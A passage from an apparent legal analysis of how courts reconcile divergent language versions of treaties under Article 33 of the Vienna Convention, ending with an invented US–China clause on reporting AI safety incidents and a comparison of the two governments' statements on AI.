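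Ordinary interpretation is sometimes enough to resolve a divergence. In 1989 a chamber of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, considered a treaty between the United States and Italy that protected "interests" in property in English and *diritti reali*, legal rights in the property itself, in Italian. One of the English word's several meanings matches the Italian, so the chamber used that one. Hansen-Lohrey (2025) points out in *Reconciling divergent meanings in the interpretation of multilingual treaties* that the chamber chose this meaning even though it recognised that the broader American reading fitted the treaty's general purpose better. Under Article 31, object and purpose is one consideration among several. It becomes the main guide if a difference remains after ordinary interpretation.

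### How many texts to compare

An interpreter may presume that the texts agree, but must compare them to discover a divergence. Article 33 does not specify who should make the comparison or when.

Hansen-Lohrey describes scholars' differing views on when interpreters should compare a treaty's authentic texts. Tabory thinks a second text is necessary only if the first is unclear. Gardiner accepts routine reliance on one text but advises interpreters to remember that the others may differ. Kuner objects that the presumption "actively hinders" the search for what the parties intended, because discrepancies are probably the norm. He suggests consulting two or three texts. Dörr thinks interpreters must compare all of them from the start.

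Dörr's view is logical, since the ordinary meaning of a term in a treaty with six authentic texts is presumably its meaning in all six. But a small country's foreign ministry can't check every clause in six languages, and requiring everyone to do so would make the presumption that the texts agree nearly useless. Tabory's approach is more practical but misses the worst cases, in which a word is clear in one language and its counterpart is just as clear but means something else. A person who reads only one of the texts will notice nothing wrong.

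Hansen-Lohrey recommends comparing two or three of a treaty's texts for routine work, and all of them if the interpreter already knows of a difference, the term is vague, or a state's obligation depends on the term. The last condition is broad, because serious treaty disputes nearly always concern an obligation. In court, the parties do much of the comparing themselves, because each has a reason to look for a text that helps its case.

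### Whether the narrower meaning should win

The best-known case on divergence is older than the Vienna Convention. Mavrommatis, a Greek businessman, held Ottoman concessions for public works in Palestine, which Britain governed under a League of Nations mandate. The British authorities then granted overlapping concessions to another businessman, Rutenberg, and Greece sued Britain on Mavrommatis's behalf.

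In 1924 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, had to decide whether it could hear the case, which it could do only if the dispute concerned the mandate. Article 11 of the mandate gave the administration power over "public ownership or control" of natural resources and public works, and the French text used *contrôle public*. The court therefore asked whether granting the Rutenberg concessions was an exercise of "public control".

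The court found that the French covered every form of *contrôle* the administration might exercise. The English seemed narrower, because "control" next to "public ownership" suggested ways of taking over a private business or dictating its policy. The court held that when one of two equally authoritative versions appears wider, it must adopt "the more limited interpretation which can be made to harmonise with both versions".

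Some jurists took this as a general rule that the narrower meaning prevails. Such a rule would be simple to apply and would hold states only to what every authentic text required. But it would favour whichever state owed the obligation, regardless of the treaty's purpose. A duty to protect refugees, for example, would extend only as far as its narrowest authentic text, and adding another authentic language could narrow the duty but never widen it.

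The ILC declined to adopt the restrictive rule that some jurists had found in *Mavrommatis*. The court had added that its conclusion applied "with especial force" because the mandate laid down Britain's obligations and because the original draft was probably in English, so the narrow result may have depended on the facts of the case. Waldock's 1964 draft did prefer a meaning common to all the texts where each text could bear more than one meaning compatible with the treaty's purposes, but its commentary warned against confusing this preference with the restrictive rule.

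The rest of the 1924 judgment gives the restrictive rule little support. In English, "public control" could mean that the government takes over and runs a business or, more widely, that it subordinates private business to public authority in some way. The court chose the wider meaning because the narrower one would have nullified *contrôle public* in the French. Rutenberg's company was officially a public utility "under Government control", and its statutes needed the High Commissioner's approval. The court concluded that the concessions could fall within Article 11, and by seven votes to five it accepted jurisdiction over part of the claim.

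A shared meaning can also be the broadest one. In *Softwood Lumber*, a 2004 World Trade Organization dispute, the Appellate Body had to decide whether standing trees were "goods". The English word has both a narrow and a broad meaning, while the French *biens* and Spanish *bienes* are broad. The Appellate Body adopted the broad English meaning because it was the one that gave effect to all three texts.

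### The Young Loan and the original language

The Young Loan arbitrators faced a similar choice but were split. *Value maintenance in the Young Loan Arbitration* (2009) traces the dispute to Germany's inability to pay its debts after the two world wars. Germany had borrowed the money in several currencies in 1930, and a 1953 debt agreement protected bondholders against exchange-rate changes. If rates moved far enough, Germany had to base payments on "the least depreciated currency". The French text had *devise la moins dépréciée* and the German *Währung mit der geringsten Abwertung*.

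Germany raised the official value of the mark in 1961 and 1969. Belgium, France, Switzerland, Britain and the United States argued that this triggered the clause because the other currencies had depreciated relative to the mark, and a currency can depreciate without any decision by its own government. Germany relied on *Abwertung*, which normally refers to a formal devaluation. Under that reading, raising the value of the mark did not trigger the clause.

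The Arbitral Tribunal for German External Debts (1980) decided for Germany by four votes to three. The majority found the English and French terms broad enough to include the German meaning, so all three texts could bear it. It added that this meaning also reconciled the texts best in view of the agreement's purpose. Hansen-Lohrey suggests that the tribunal gave this additional reason in case anyone doubted that the English and French could bear the German meaning. With three arbitrators dissenting, it is hard to regard the answer as obvious.

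The tribunal also declined to give special weight to the original drafting language, because paragraph 1 makes the authentic texts equal. This departed from *Mavrommatis*, where the court found further support for its conclusion in the fact that the text was probably drafted in English. The tribunal's approach fits the argument that a state accepts the version its legislators read, whichever language the negotiators used.

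### "Ought" and *doivent* in LaGrand

In *LaGrand*, the ICJ had to decide the extent of its own powers. Arizona was about to execute Walter LaGrand, a German national whom American officials had not told of his right to help from the German consulate. Germany went to the ICJ, which issued an emergency order on 3 March 1999 that the United States "should take all measures at its disposal" to prevent the execution until the court had decided the case, but Arizona executed him that day.

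The United States argued that the order was not binding. The court had issued it under Article 41 of its Statute, the treaty that sets out how the court works.

| Subject of the wording in Article 41 | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| What the court may do | "indicate" measures | *indiquer* ("indicate") |
| What should happen to the measures | they "ought to be taken" | they *doivent être prises* ("must be taken") |
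| What the court notifies to the parties | "the measures suggested" | *l'indication de ces mesures* ("the indication of these measures") |

The two versions of the Statute are equally authentic, and neither the Statute nor the UN Charter has a rule for resolving a divergence between the versions. The ICJ (2001) therefore applied paragraph 4 of Article 33. It reasoned that the Statute's object and purpose is to let the court settle disputes by binding decisions, and that Article 41 of the Statute prevents the parties from damaging the rights in dispute before the court can rule on them. If a party could ignore emergency measures, the final judgment might come too late. The court concluded that the measures are binding.

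The ICJ considered the preparatory work unnecessary but discussed it anyway. In 1920 the Brazilian jurist Raul Fernandes had proposed letting the court "order" (*ordonner*) measures. The drafters preferred *indiquer* because the court could not enforce its decisions. They then changed "suggest" to "indicate" in the first paragraph of the English text to match the French, but left "suggested" in the second. The ICJ replied that a decision can be binding even if the court cannot enforce it.

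The court found that the United States had breached the order. American officials had passed it to the governor of Arizona without comment or even a plea for a temporary stay. The order did not require them to succeed in preventing the execution, but they could have done more.

The court's account of the purpose is persuasive but not neutral. The United States had suggested that states might well accept binding final judgments while giving the court less authority over temporary measures. If the Statute's purpose was to create a court whose powers states would accept, the weaker English verbs might have been deliberate. The court described the purpose more broadly, as settling disputes by binding decisions, which made the French *doivent* fit better. Paragraph 4 requires interpreters to consider the treaty's object and purpose but does not specify how broadly to define them.

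### An investment claim that depended on "if"

Differences between language versions can also determine whether a case goes ahead. Kılıç, a Turkish construction company, brought a claim against Turkmenistan under the two countries' 1992 investment treaty without first taking its complaint to Turkmenistan's courts. In *Decision on Article VII.2 of the Turkey-Turkmenistan Bilateral Investment Treaty* (2012), a tribunal at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, had to decide whether the treaty required the company to go to those courts first.

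The English version allows arbitration "provided that, if" the investor has gone to the local courts "and" they have not given a final award within one year. This is ungrammatical. Removing "if" would require an investor to go to the local courts before arbitration, while removing "and" could mean that the one-year wait applies only to investors who choose to go to court. The linguist Jaklin Kornfilt testified that she would remove "if" because "provided that" already creates a condition.

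The Russian version was the only other authentic text, and the tribunal could not read it. Both sides had at first used a literal English translation that also contained "if". Three days before the hearing, Turkmenistan submitted a new translation without it. The translators explained that Russian syntax needs the word but that it adds no second condition. The tribunal proposed hiring its own translator, and Kılıç objected. The tribunal then accepted the new translation and found that the Russian clearly made the local courts compulsory.

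Since the English remained ambiguous, the tribunal turned to Article 32. Turkey had concluded four similar treaties within five days in 1992. The authentic Turkish text of the treaty with Kazakhstan made recourse to local courts compulsory, as did the Turkish translation of the Turkmenistan treaty in Turkey's official gazette. A letter from Turkey's Council of Ministers to parliament had described recourse to local courts as optional, but the tribunal gave more weight to the published translation. A version with no authority under paragraph 2 can therefore still influence the result.

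The tribunal added that paragraph 4 would have led to the same answer, because an ambiguous text can be read as compulsory but a clearly compulsory text cannot be read as optional. This reasoning resembles a rule in Waldock's draft, under which a clear text would have determined the meaning of an obscure one. In 2013 the ICSID tribunal dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction.

Two years later, the tribunal in *Sehil v. Turkmenistan* interpreted the same clause and held that going to the local courts was optional. It regarded the Russian text as a poor translation of the English that was ambiguous in the same way. *The Kilic and Sehil Decisions*, a legal article, compares the two rulings. In a third case, *İçkale v. Turkmenistan*, the parties again disagreed about how to translate the Russian. IISD's *Turkey–Turkmenistan BIT* (2016) reports that the tribunal found the claims admissible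 but dismissed them on the merits.

A commentary published by the law journal CILJ offers a partial explanation. Each tribunal relied on a different English translation, supplied by the parties. Arbitrators who can't read a text find it hard to reject a translation both sides accept. Article 33 makes the Russian and English texts equally authoritative, but in these hearings the tribunals' understanding of the Russian text depended on the translator.

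### When no meaning reconciles the texts

Paragraph 4 seems to assume that some meaning will reconcile the texts. It has no separate rule for when one text requires an action that another forbids. A strict court might conclude that the parties never agreed on the point, but that conclusion fits poorly with Waldock's premise that they had one common intention. Scholars generally accept that an interpreter may choose the text that best serves the treaty's purpose, but they disagree about how soon the interpreter may do so. In Hansen-Lohrey's account, Linderfalk allows the choice as soon as Articles 31 and 32 have failed. Shelton would first try to combine the meanings, and Gardiner would first try to extract one that reconciles them.

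Hansen-Lohrey organises the process into three steps:

1. Use Articles 31 and 32 to look for a meaning that all the texts already have in common.
2. If there isn't one, take the meanings that are closest and interpret them towards each other in the light of the treaty's purpose, as far as the treaty allows.
3. If they still conflict, choose the available meaning that best serves the purpose.

An African refugee convention, for example, has authentic English, French and Arabic texts. It protects people who flee events that seriously disturb "public order", *ordre public* or, in Arabic, *al-nizam al-'amm*. The English term mainly covers public peace and safety. The French can also include the active protection of individual rights, and the Arabic adds public morality. Hansen-Lohrey would read the term to include the protection of rights, because the convention exists to protect refugees. On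 the narrower English reading, people who fled a government that severely violated human rights but kept the streets orderly might have no claim under that part of the refugee definition.

The method stops an interpreter from choosing a favourite text too early and gives a court a sequence of reasons to record. It also shows why taking only the overlap between the texts may be wrong, since in this example the overlap is the same as the English meaning.

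But the steps are less separate than they look. People who want different outcomes will probably disagree about how far a word can stretch before its meaning becomes new. Hansen-Lohrey acknowledges that *LaGrand* could belong to the second step or the third, because the ICJ did not explain whether it was reading "ought" as "must" or simply preferring the French. If the leading case fits either step, the distinction may matter more to scholars than to judges. A treaty's purposes can also conflict. Another purpose of the refugee convention is to stop refugees from attacking other African states, so a government could defend a narrower definition without ignoring the convention's aims.

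### Martino's criticism

*Determining Indeterminacy*, a law journal note by Martino, argues that Article 33 gives a "veneer of certainty" to a process with no certain answer. By presuming that the texts are equal and mean the same thing, Article 33 suggests that there is a single meaning to find. In practice, the interpreter has discretion to make an overall judgment that reflects other values, such as legitimacy. Martino's example is *LaGrand*, in which the ICJ used Article 33 to strengthen its own legitimacy. Parties to a dispute can also allege a difference between the texts as a tactic, simply to rebut the presumption.

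The Turkmenistan cases support Martino, because tribunals applying the same article to the same clause disagreed. So does the split in the Young Loan arbitration. But treaties in a single language can be indeterminate too, and judges disagree about them. Hernández (2015) notes that it has been relatively uncontested for decades that law can be indeterminate because it is rooted in language. The CILJ commentary also accepts that the Convention leaves room for discretion, but does not treat the conflicting results as undermining the rules.

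Article 33 rules out some arguments, though several reasonable ones may remain. A government cannot insist on the English text merely because the negotiators spoke English, or ignore an authentic text because its officials cannot read it. It has to show that its preferred meaning is compatible with the other authentic texts, or explain why no meaning reconciles them all.

Martino's more troubling point is that when a dispute never reaches a court, two governments with opposing views can use the flexibility of Article 33's rules to defend their positions indefinitely. Martino thinks the rules at least give them a common framework for discussion, but the flexibility is better suited to a neutral judge, who can weigh the arguments and then decide. This problem is relevant to the United States and China because neither accepts the ICJ's general compulsory jurisdiction. Unless they agreed to arbitration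 or another procedure, nobody would have the authority to decide which of them had reconciled the texts correctly.

### Whom the rule binds

China joined the Vienna Convention in 1997. The United States signed it in 1970 but has never ratified it, so it has no treaty obligation to follow Article 33. The Convention applies only to treaties that states conclude after it enters into force for them.

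The rule can still apply as customary international law, which consists of practices that states generally follow because they regard them as legally required. Custom binds states even if they have not joined a treaty containing the same rule. In *LaGrand*, the ICJ held that paragraph 4 "reflects customary international law" and applied it against the United States when interpreting its own Statute, which is decades older than the Convention.

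The court stated this finding in a clause, without surveying state practice, but the finding has been widely accepted. Arginelli reports that most international courts and tribunals treat Article 33 as a codification of custom. The *Kılıç* tribunal relied on the ICJ when it applied the article to Turkey, which is not a party to the Convention either. The United States regards many of the Convention's rules as customary. American lawyers would therefore have difficulty arguing that Article 33's method did not apply to a future treaty with China, although the two countries could agree on a different method in the treaty.

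### Why non-binding declarations fall outside Article 33

Article 33 applies to treaties, which the Convention defines as agreements between states that are in writing and governed by international law. Political declarations, such as those of the AI summits, fall outside this definition because the governments that issue them do not intend to create legal obligations. Parallel statements also fall outside it, and they have no common text to reconcile.

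A document can be a treaty whatever its title. In 1994 the ICJ held that signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia were a binding agreement, because they recorded commitments that the governments had accepted. A "joint statement" on AI that recorded such commitments could also be a treaty, and Article 33 would then apply to its authentic versions.

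Lawyers may borrow the treaty rules to interpret other texts that have legal effects. Hernández observes that they often argue for extending Articles 31 to 33 to international legal texts that are not treaties. In 2010 the ICJ accepted that the Convention's rules on interpretation could provide guidance for reading Security Council resolutions, but noted that other factors also matter. Resolution 242, which the Council adopted after the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, shows how long a difference between language versions can last without a ruling. The English calls for Israeli withdrawal "from territories occupied in the recent conflict", while the French has *des territoires occupés*, which can mean "from *the* occupied territories". Governments still disagree about whether the resolution refers to all of them.

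## A worked example: a duty to report AI safety incidents

Suppose a binding treaty between the United States and China, with equally authentic English and Chinese texts, contains this invented clause: "Each Party shall notify the other of any serious AI safety incident." For "AI safety incident," the Chinese text uses 人工智能安全事件 (rengong zhineng anquan shijian, "AI 安全 incident"). The treaty does not define the term or name a prevailing text.

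Three events, also invented, test the clause:

- An AI agent that schedules maintenance for a power grid misunderstands an instruction and disconnects a substation. Two hospitals lose power and several patients die. Nobody attacked the agent.
- The intelligence service of a third country copies the weights of an unreleased model from a laboratory. Weights are the trained numbers that make up a model, so the thieves can now run it themselves.
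- A chatbot gives thousands of users in China an account of a historical event that the Chinese authorities ban.

### What each text covers on its ordinary meaning

The power cut is the easy case, since it is a safety incident in English and an 安全 incident in Chinese.

Engineers would class the theft as a security incident, but a lawyer could find some support for calling it a safety incident in California's SB 53, which counts unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident" if it results in death or injury. The Chinese term easily covers the theft. Chinese laws often use 事故 (shigu, "accident") for events such as food poisoning and 事件 (shijian, "incident" or "event") for cyber incidents. A drafter who wanted to cover only accidents might have chosen 人工智能安全事故, so the use of 事件 in the invented clause slightly favours including the theft.

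The banned answer could be an 安全 incident in Chinese, though it is not a safety incident in ordinary English. China's 2017 emergency plan for cybersecurity incidents has a category for 信息内容安全事件 (xinxi neirong anquan shijian, "information content 安全 incidents"), which covers the spread of prohibited information. An official who works with that plan might assume the treaty term is equally broad.

| Event | "AI safety incident" | 人工智能安全事件 |
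|---|---|---|
| Agent causes a fatal power cut | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign service steals weights | Probably not | Yes |
| Chatbot produces banned content | No | Possibly |

Domestic usage is only weak evidence of what a treaty means. If it were decisive, either country could change its treaty duties by amending its own regulations. Treaty drafters sometimes explicitly separate a term's treaty meaning from its domestic meaning. For example, Article 2 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties Between States and International Organizations* (1986) lets each state use the convention's defined terms differently in its internal law.

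### 安全 in an authentic Chinese treaty

Wording in an existing treaty is better evidence because states have accepted it. The authentic Chinese text of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) uses 安全 for both "security" and "safety." "Security of person" in Article 9 is 人身安全 (renshen anquan), and "public safety" in Article 18 is 公共安全 (gonggong anquan).

Article 21 puts the two words side by side, in "national security or public safety". The Chinese text uses 安全 for "security" but 公共安甯 (gonggong anning), roughly "public peace", for "public safety". The translators probably wanted to avoid repeating 安全, as the UN's translators did decades later with "safe, secure" AI. The English has "public safety" in both Article 18 and Article 21, so the two articles probably protect the same thing, though someone who read only the Chinese might conclude otherwise.

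The Covenant has another Chinese version, which is not authentic but is widely used. The University of Minnesota's *The International Bill of Human Rights*, an online collection, labels the two versions "1966" and "1970's version". A UN book of human rights treaties prints the later version as the text that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966, including Article 53, under which the Chinese text is equally authentic.

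| English | Authentic Chinese text | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| "peoples", who have a right of self-determination (Article 1) | 民族 (minzu), "nations" or "ethnic groups" | 人民 (renmin), "people" |
| "right to life" (Article 6) | 生存权 (shengcun quan), "right to survival" | 生命权 (shengming quan), "right to life" |
| "to have or to adopt" a religion (Article 18) | 保有或采奉 (baoyou huo caifeng), "keep or adopt" | 维持或改变 (weichi huo gaibian), "maintain or change" |
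| "public safety" (Article 21) | 公共安甯 (gonggong anning) | 公共安全 (gonggong anquan) |

Some of these differences are politically sensitive. China uses 民族 for its 56 official ethnic groups, so the authentic text gives a Tibetan who claims self-determination a better argument than the later version does. The UN adds to the confusion by using 人民 in the Chinese version of its *General comment No. 12* (1984), a commentary on Article 1 by the committee that monitors the Covenant.

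Hong Kong's government discovered the problem while preparing a bill of rights based on the Covenant. A government lawyer admitted in a letter to the Foreign Office in London that "we have been using the 'wrong' one" (Attorney General's Chambers, *Bill of Rights*, 1991). Officials had obtained their text from the UN's human rights centre in Geneva. The drafter responsible for the Chinese bill had never been happy with that text, and an adviser to the group checking the bill noticed that another publication had different wording. When the lawyers wrote to Geneva, the centre could not explain why it had produced a second text.

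Dykes (1991), who signed the letter, guessed that someone had wanted a version mainland readers would find easier. He believed Taiwanese translators had prepared the official text in the 1960s. Hong Kong went back to the official wording for its bill. The government's website now uses the wording the UN General Assembly adopted, but gives it the later version's title and puts the original title in a footnote.

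China has also treated the 1966 wording as authentic. In 2001 it asked the UN to replace 盟约 (mengyue), which suggests an alliance, with 公约 (gongyue), the usual word for a convention, in this Covenant and its counterpart on economic and social rights. In its explanation, printed in the UN's *Proposal of Correction to the Original of the Covenant* (2001), China called the change "purely technical" and noted that the authentic Chinese text had not changed since 1966. Parties and signatories had 90 days to object, and none did, according to the UN's *Rectification of the Original of the Covenant (Chinese Authentic Text)* (2002). A correction that decided whether governments had to report stolen AI models would be much more likely to draw an objection.

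An interpreter therefore has to establish which Chinese text is authentic before comparing it with the English. A later translation may still help. Arginelli reproduces a paragraph of Waldock's 1964 draft that allowed interpreters to consult a non-authentic version if it helped show what the parties intended. But a translation from the 1970s is poor evidence of what they intended in 1966.

### If the preamble is about accidents

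Suppose the preamble to the invented treaty expresses concern about "malfunctions and unintended behaviour of AI systems". The parties must then report the power cut. Both texts cover it, so the presumption that they have the same meaning holds, and the parties would probably argue only about how many deaths make an incident "serious".

The presumption is harder to apply to the theft, because it doesn't indicate which meaning the texts share. The American side could argue that 安全 sometimes means only "safety", as in Article 18 of the Covenant, and that this is the common meaning. An ICJ chamber reasoned similarly in 1989, when it chose the sense of "interests" that matched a narrower Italian term.

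The Chinese side could reply that 安全 is broad rather than ambiguous, like *biens* in *Softwood Lumber*. The interpreter should then look for an equally broad meaning of "safety", and SB 53 suggests that English has one.

Lawyers could reasonably disagree about this. The Chinese side seems to have the better account of ordinary speech, since someone can ask whether a neighbourhood is 安全 without having decided whether they mean traffic or burglars. The American side might cite Waldock's abandoned rule that a clear text determines the meaning of an obscure one. But a broad word is not necessarily obscure, and the Chinese side could reply that the disputed limits are those of "safety".

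This preamble probably settles the matter in favour of the Americans. The treaty's purpose is to warn the other country about faults in AI systems, and a theft need not reveal any fault. The context and purpose support reading 安全 as "safety", so the parties need not report the theft. An interpreter could reach this result under Article 31 without the reconciliation rule in Article 33.

The duty also does not cover the banned content. The English text does not include it, the Chinese text can be read to exclude it, and nothing in the preamble suggests that the parties were concerned about political speech.

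### If the preamble is about international security

Now suppose the preamble expresses concern that advanced AI "may threaten international peace and security". In Chinese, "international peace and security" is 国际和平与安全 (guoji heping yu anquan), so 安全 appears in both the preamble and the duty, which makes it natural to connect them. The English text has "security" in the preamble and "safety" in the duty, and its readers may conclude that the drafters deliberately used different words.

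The argument for reporting the theft is now much stronger. A third country's armed forces may have obtained a powerful model, which could threaten international security. The broad meaning fits the Chinese text, is arguably compatible with the English, and serves the treaty's purpose. If the texts still differ after ordinary interpretation, this meaning probably reconciles them best.

The American side could still reasonably reply that a duty limited to accidents could also serve international security, because a government that quickly learns of a power cut is less likely to mistake it for an attack. The 1989 ICJ case is also a precedent for the narrower meaning. A tribunal could split on this point, as the Young Loan arbitrators did over *Abwertung*.

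If Chinese intelligence had stolen the weights from an American laboratory, the thieves would learn from the notification that the Americans had discovered the theft. The clause has no exception for this. An American lawyer would argue that the clause, interpreted in good faith, can't require a victim to alert the thief. A tribunal might agree, but it would have to find some basis for the exception.

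The power cut is still reportable, but a government could argue that in a treaty about international security, an incident is "serious" only if it could affect another country. The preamble would then exclude some accidents from the duty to report, even though it extends that duty to the theft.

The Chinese argument is a little stronger for the banned content. A Chinese lawyer could say that international security depends on the security of states, which in Chinese doctrine includes political security. But the preamble refers to *international* security, and "safety" is a very strained description of control over political speech. The result would also be unreasonable. American chatbots can at any time produce text that China bans, and the United States would have to report the serious cases as incidents even though the speech was lawful under American law.

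Other cases are harder. If a chatbot produced the banned text because an intruder had tampered with it, the intrusion could be reportable whatever the text was about. If the text persuaded users to attack a consulate, lawyers could reasonably argue that the violence made it an incident, so a government would not have to rely on the ban.

| Event | Preamble about accidents | Preamble about international security |
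|---|---|---|
| Fatal power cut | Report | Probably report, with more room to argue that a local accident is not "serious" |
| Stolen weights | Probably no duty | Probably report, but open to serious dispute |
| Banned content | No duty | Probably no duty |

The preparatory work could change the answer on the theft. If an early English draft said "safety and security incidents" and the delegates deleted "and security", that would be good evidence that they meant to leave attacks out. But the Chinese drafts might say 安全事件 both before and after the deletion, because translators had no convenient way to repeat 安全. American officials would then have a record of a concession that Chinese officials, working from their own drafts, would not see. A tribunal would need to know whether anyone had explained the deletion to the Chinese delegation.

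### If the English says "security"

If the English clause instead required notice of "any serious AI security incident" and the Chinese text stayed the same, the theft would plainly be reportable with either preamble.

The power cut becomes the difficult case. Given the preamble about international security, the interpreter can read 安全 as protection against deliberate threats, which matches the English. The accident would then fall outside the duty. But the engineers may need days to rule out an attack, and if there was one, a government that waits for their conclusion may warn the other side too late. A cautious government would therefore report the power cut first and classify it later.

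If the preamble is about accidents, excluding the power cut would mean that the treaty's main duty did not apply to the accidents it was meant to address. An interpreter would have good reason to stretch the meaning of "security" or, if that proved impossible, to choose the Chinese text because it serves the treaty's purpose better. Some lawyers would object that this is correcting a drafting mistake rather than interpreting the treaty.

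The change also gives the Chinese side a better argument about the banned content, because "security" is closer than "safety" to the political meaning of 安全. But the result would probably stay the same, because an ordinary reader of "AI security incident" would still not think of a chatbot's opinions about history.

### How tribunals have read a disputed clause in Chinese treaties

In real disputes under China's investment treaties, tribunals have differed widely over a much less troublesome expression. Many of the early treaties allow arbitration of a dispute "involving the amount of compensation for expropriation" (a government's taking of property). On a narrow reading, arbitrators can set the amount only after a court or the government has established that there was a taking. On a broad reading, "involving" also lets them decide whether there was one.

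Wolters Kluwer's *Another misapplication of MFN*, a legal commentary, describes a claim by Tza Yap Shum, who had invested in a fish products company in Peru and objected to the tax authorities' actions. In ICSID's *Decisión Sobre Jurisdicción y Competencia* (2009), the tribunal accepted jurisdiction over the expropriation claim. In *Sanum v. Laos*, at the Permanent Court of Arbitration, Laos argued for the narrow reading. According to the award, Laos contrasted the treaty's wording with a broader phrase the drafters had not used, "dispute[s] involving expropriation". That tribunal also chose the broad reading.

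The tribunal in *Beijing Urban Construction Group Co. Ltd. v. Republic of Yemen* considered the narrow and broad readings, the context and the treaty's purpose before turning to the relevance of China's other investment treaties. Tribunals that interpreted China's treaties with Mongolia and Ghana preferred narrow readings and dismissed the claims. The treaties differed. The one with Ghana, for example, expressly gave local courts the power to review an expropriation.

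More recently, the mining company Junefield brought a claim against Ecuador. In PCA's *Partial Award on Jurisdiction* (2025), the tribunal rejected Ecuador's argument that a state's consent to arbitration must be interpreted restrictively. It held that consent should be interpreted under the ordinary rules, neither restrictively nor liberally. A majority then decided, with one arbitrator dissenting, that the tribunal could determine whether an expropriation had taken place.

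The United States could adapt Ecuador's argument to the invented clause and say that a duty to reveal thefts from its laboratories is so intrusive that the treaty must state it clearly. The Junefield tribunal's reasoning suggests that there should be no special presumption for or against the duty, but the tribunal was interpreting an arbitration clause, and its award would not bind another tribunal.

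The cases are weaker evidence about translation. The argument was largely about the English word "involving", and the Junefield award quotes the clause in English. None clearly establishes how a tribunal would reconcile a broad Chinese word with a narrower English one. The decisions also have translation problems. The Tza Yap Shum decision is in Spanish, and the International Arbitration Database's *Señor Tza Yap Shum v. The Republic of Peru* notes that its editors removed an unofficial English translation because of inaccuracies.

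### When no court can decide

A tribunal would at least give the two governments an answer. Without a tribunal, each government applies its own interpretation. The preamble to the United Nations text of the 1986 convention commits the parties to the principle that states should settle treaty disputes peacefully, but that principle does not give any particular court jurisdiction over a missed notification.

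Suppose a third country steals an American model in March. Officials in Washington classify the theft as a security incident and do not notify Beijing. In June, Chinese officials read about it in a newspaper and accuse the United States of breaching the treaty. The Americans reply that they had no duty to report. Each side can defend its position with the arguments above, and each may suspect that the other invented its interpretation after the event. Such a misunderstanding is a practical concern because the two countries agreed on an incident channel in September 2026.

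A lack of reports is hard to interpret. If Beijing receives no reports of stolen models for a year, there may have been no thefts, the laboratories may have failed to notice a theft, or Washington may think the clause does not cover theft. Only the last explanation involves a translation divergence. The two governments could exchange accident reports for years without discovering that they disagree about whether the clause covers theft.

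Governments may also favour a broad interpretation when they want information and a narrow one when they would have to provide it. China's reading of 安全 would oblige it to report thefts from its own laboratories, though it might regard such thefts as state secrets. If China kept a theft quiet and the United States found out, Washington could cite the silence as evidence that China did not believe in its own interpretation.

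Voluntary reports create a different problem, because the parties' practice can be evidence of what a treaty means. If an American official reported a theft as a courtesy, China might cite the report to argue that the duty covers theft. A cautious lawyer would add a sentence saying that the United States was not obliged to send the report.

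## How wording differed in US–China statements on AI

In the 1979 communiqué that established diplomatic relations, the United States "acknowledges the Chinese position" that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it. The Chinese text uses 承认 (chengren) for "acknowledges", which can mean admitting or noting something but is also the diplomatic word for "recognise". The same communiqué uses it where the United States recognises the government in Beijing. The Shanghai Communiqué of 1972 used the weaker 认识到 (renshi dao, "is aware that"). American officials told the Senate in 1979 that they regarded the English word as binding. A reader can reasonably find American acceptance of China's claim in the Chinese text but not in the English. The stronger word probably made the communiqué easier for Beijing to accept, and the two governments still disagree about what the communiqué committed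 the United States to.

That communiqué was a single text in two languages, but on AI the United States and China have mostly published parallel statements, which Article 33 does not govern. The differences between these statements come from translation, political word choices or different agendas.

### Three meetings under Biden

The table compares the key wording from the meetings of 2023 and 2024.

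| Meeting | US English | Chinese | China's English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, California, November 2023 | "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety" | 建立人工智能政府间对话 (jianli rengong zhineng zhengfujian duihua, "establish an intergovernmental dialogue on AI") | Government talks on AI |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Discussions on "AI risk and safety" | 人工智能政府间对话首次会议 (rengong zhineng zhengfujian duihua shouci huiyi, "first meeting of the intergovernmental dialogue on AI") | First meeting of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI |
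| Lima, November 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | 应维持由人类控制核武器使用决定 (ying weichi you renlei kongzhi hewuqi shiyong jueding) | Nearly the same as the American wording |

At Woodside, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. The White House said the talks were meant to address risks and improve safety. China listed them among areas for cooperation, alongside counternarcotics and military communication, without stating a purpose. The Chinese item has no word that could be translated as "safety" or "risk", so translation did not cause this difference. The Chinese phrase for "establish an intergovernmental dialogue" sounds more permanent than "government talks" in China's own English version, but this is a minor difference in style.

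After the talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024, American officials reported a discussion of AI risk and safety and repeated the phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy". Chinese officials listed the technological risks of AI, global governance and other matters of concern to each side, and wanted AI to be 有益、安全、公平 ("beneficial, safe and fair"), the same adjectives that Xinhua later used for WAICO. Each government also published a complaint that the other left out. The Americans had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

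The two governments had different agendas for the talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw them partly as a way to stabilise the wider relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while the White House National Security Council and the State Department, which led the US side, saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a "mismatch" because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Brookings also describes the meeting as focused on military applications of AI, a subject neither government mentioned in its public account.

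The vague Chinese wording from Woodside may have contributed to the mismatch, since it gave Beijing no particular reason to send people who test models. But China's Foreign Ministry would probably have led the delegation whatever the wording. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of the talks modest.

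The wording did match in Lima, where Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese text uses 控制 (kongzhi), the closest equivalent of "control". The two sides had evidently negotiated this sentence, or at least compared versions. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the talks of autumn 2026, calls the affirmation the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

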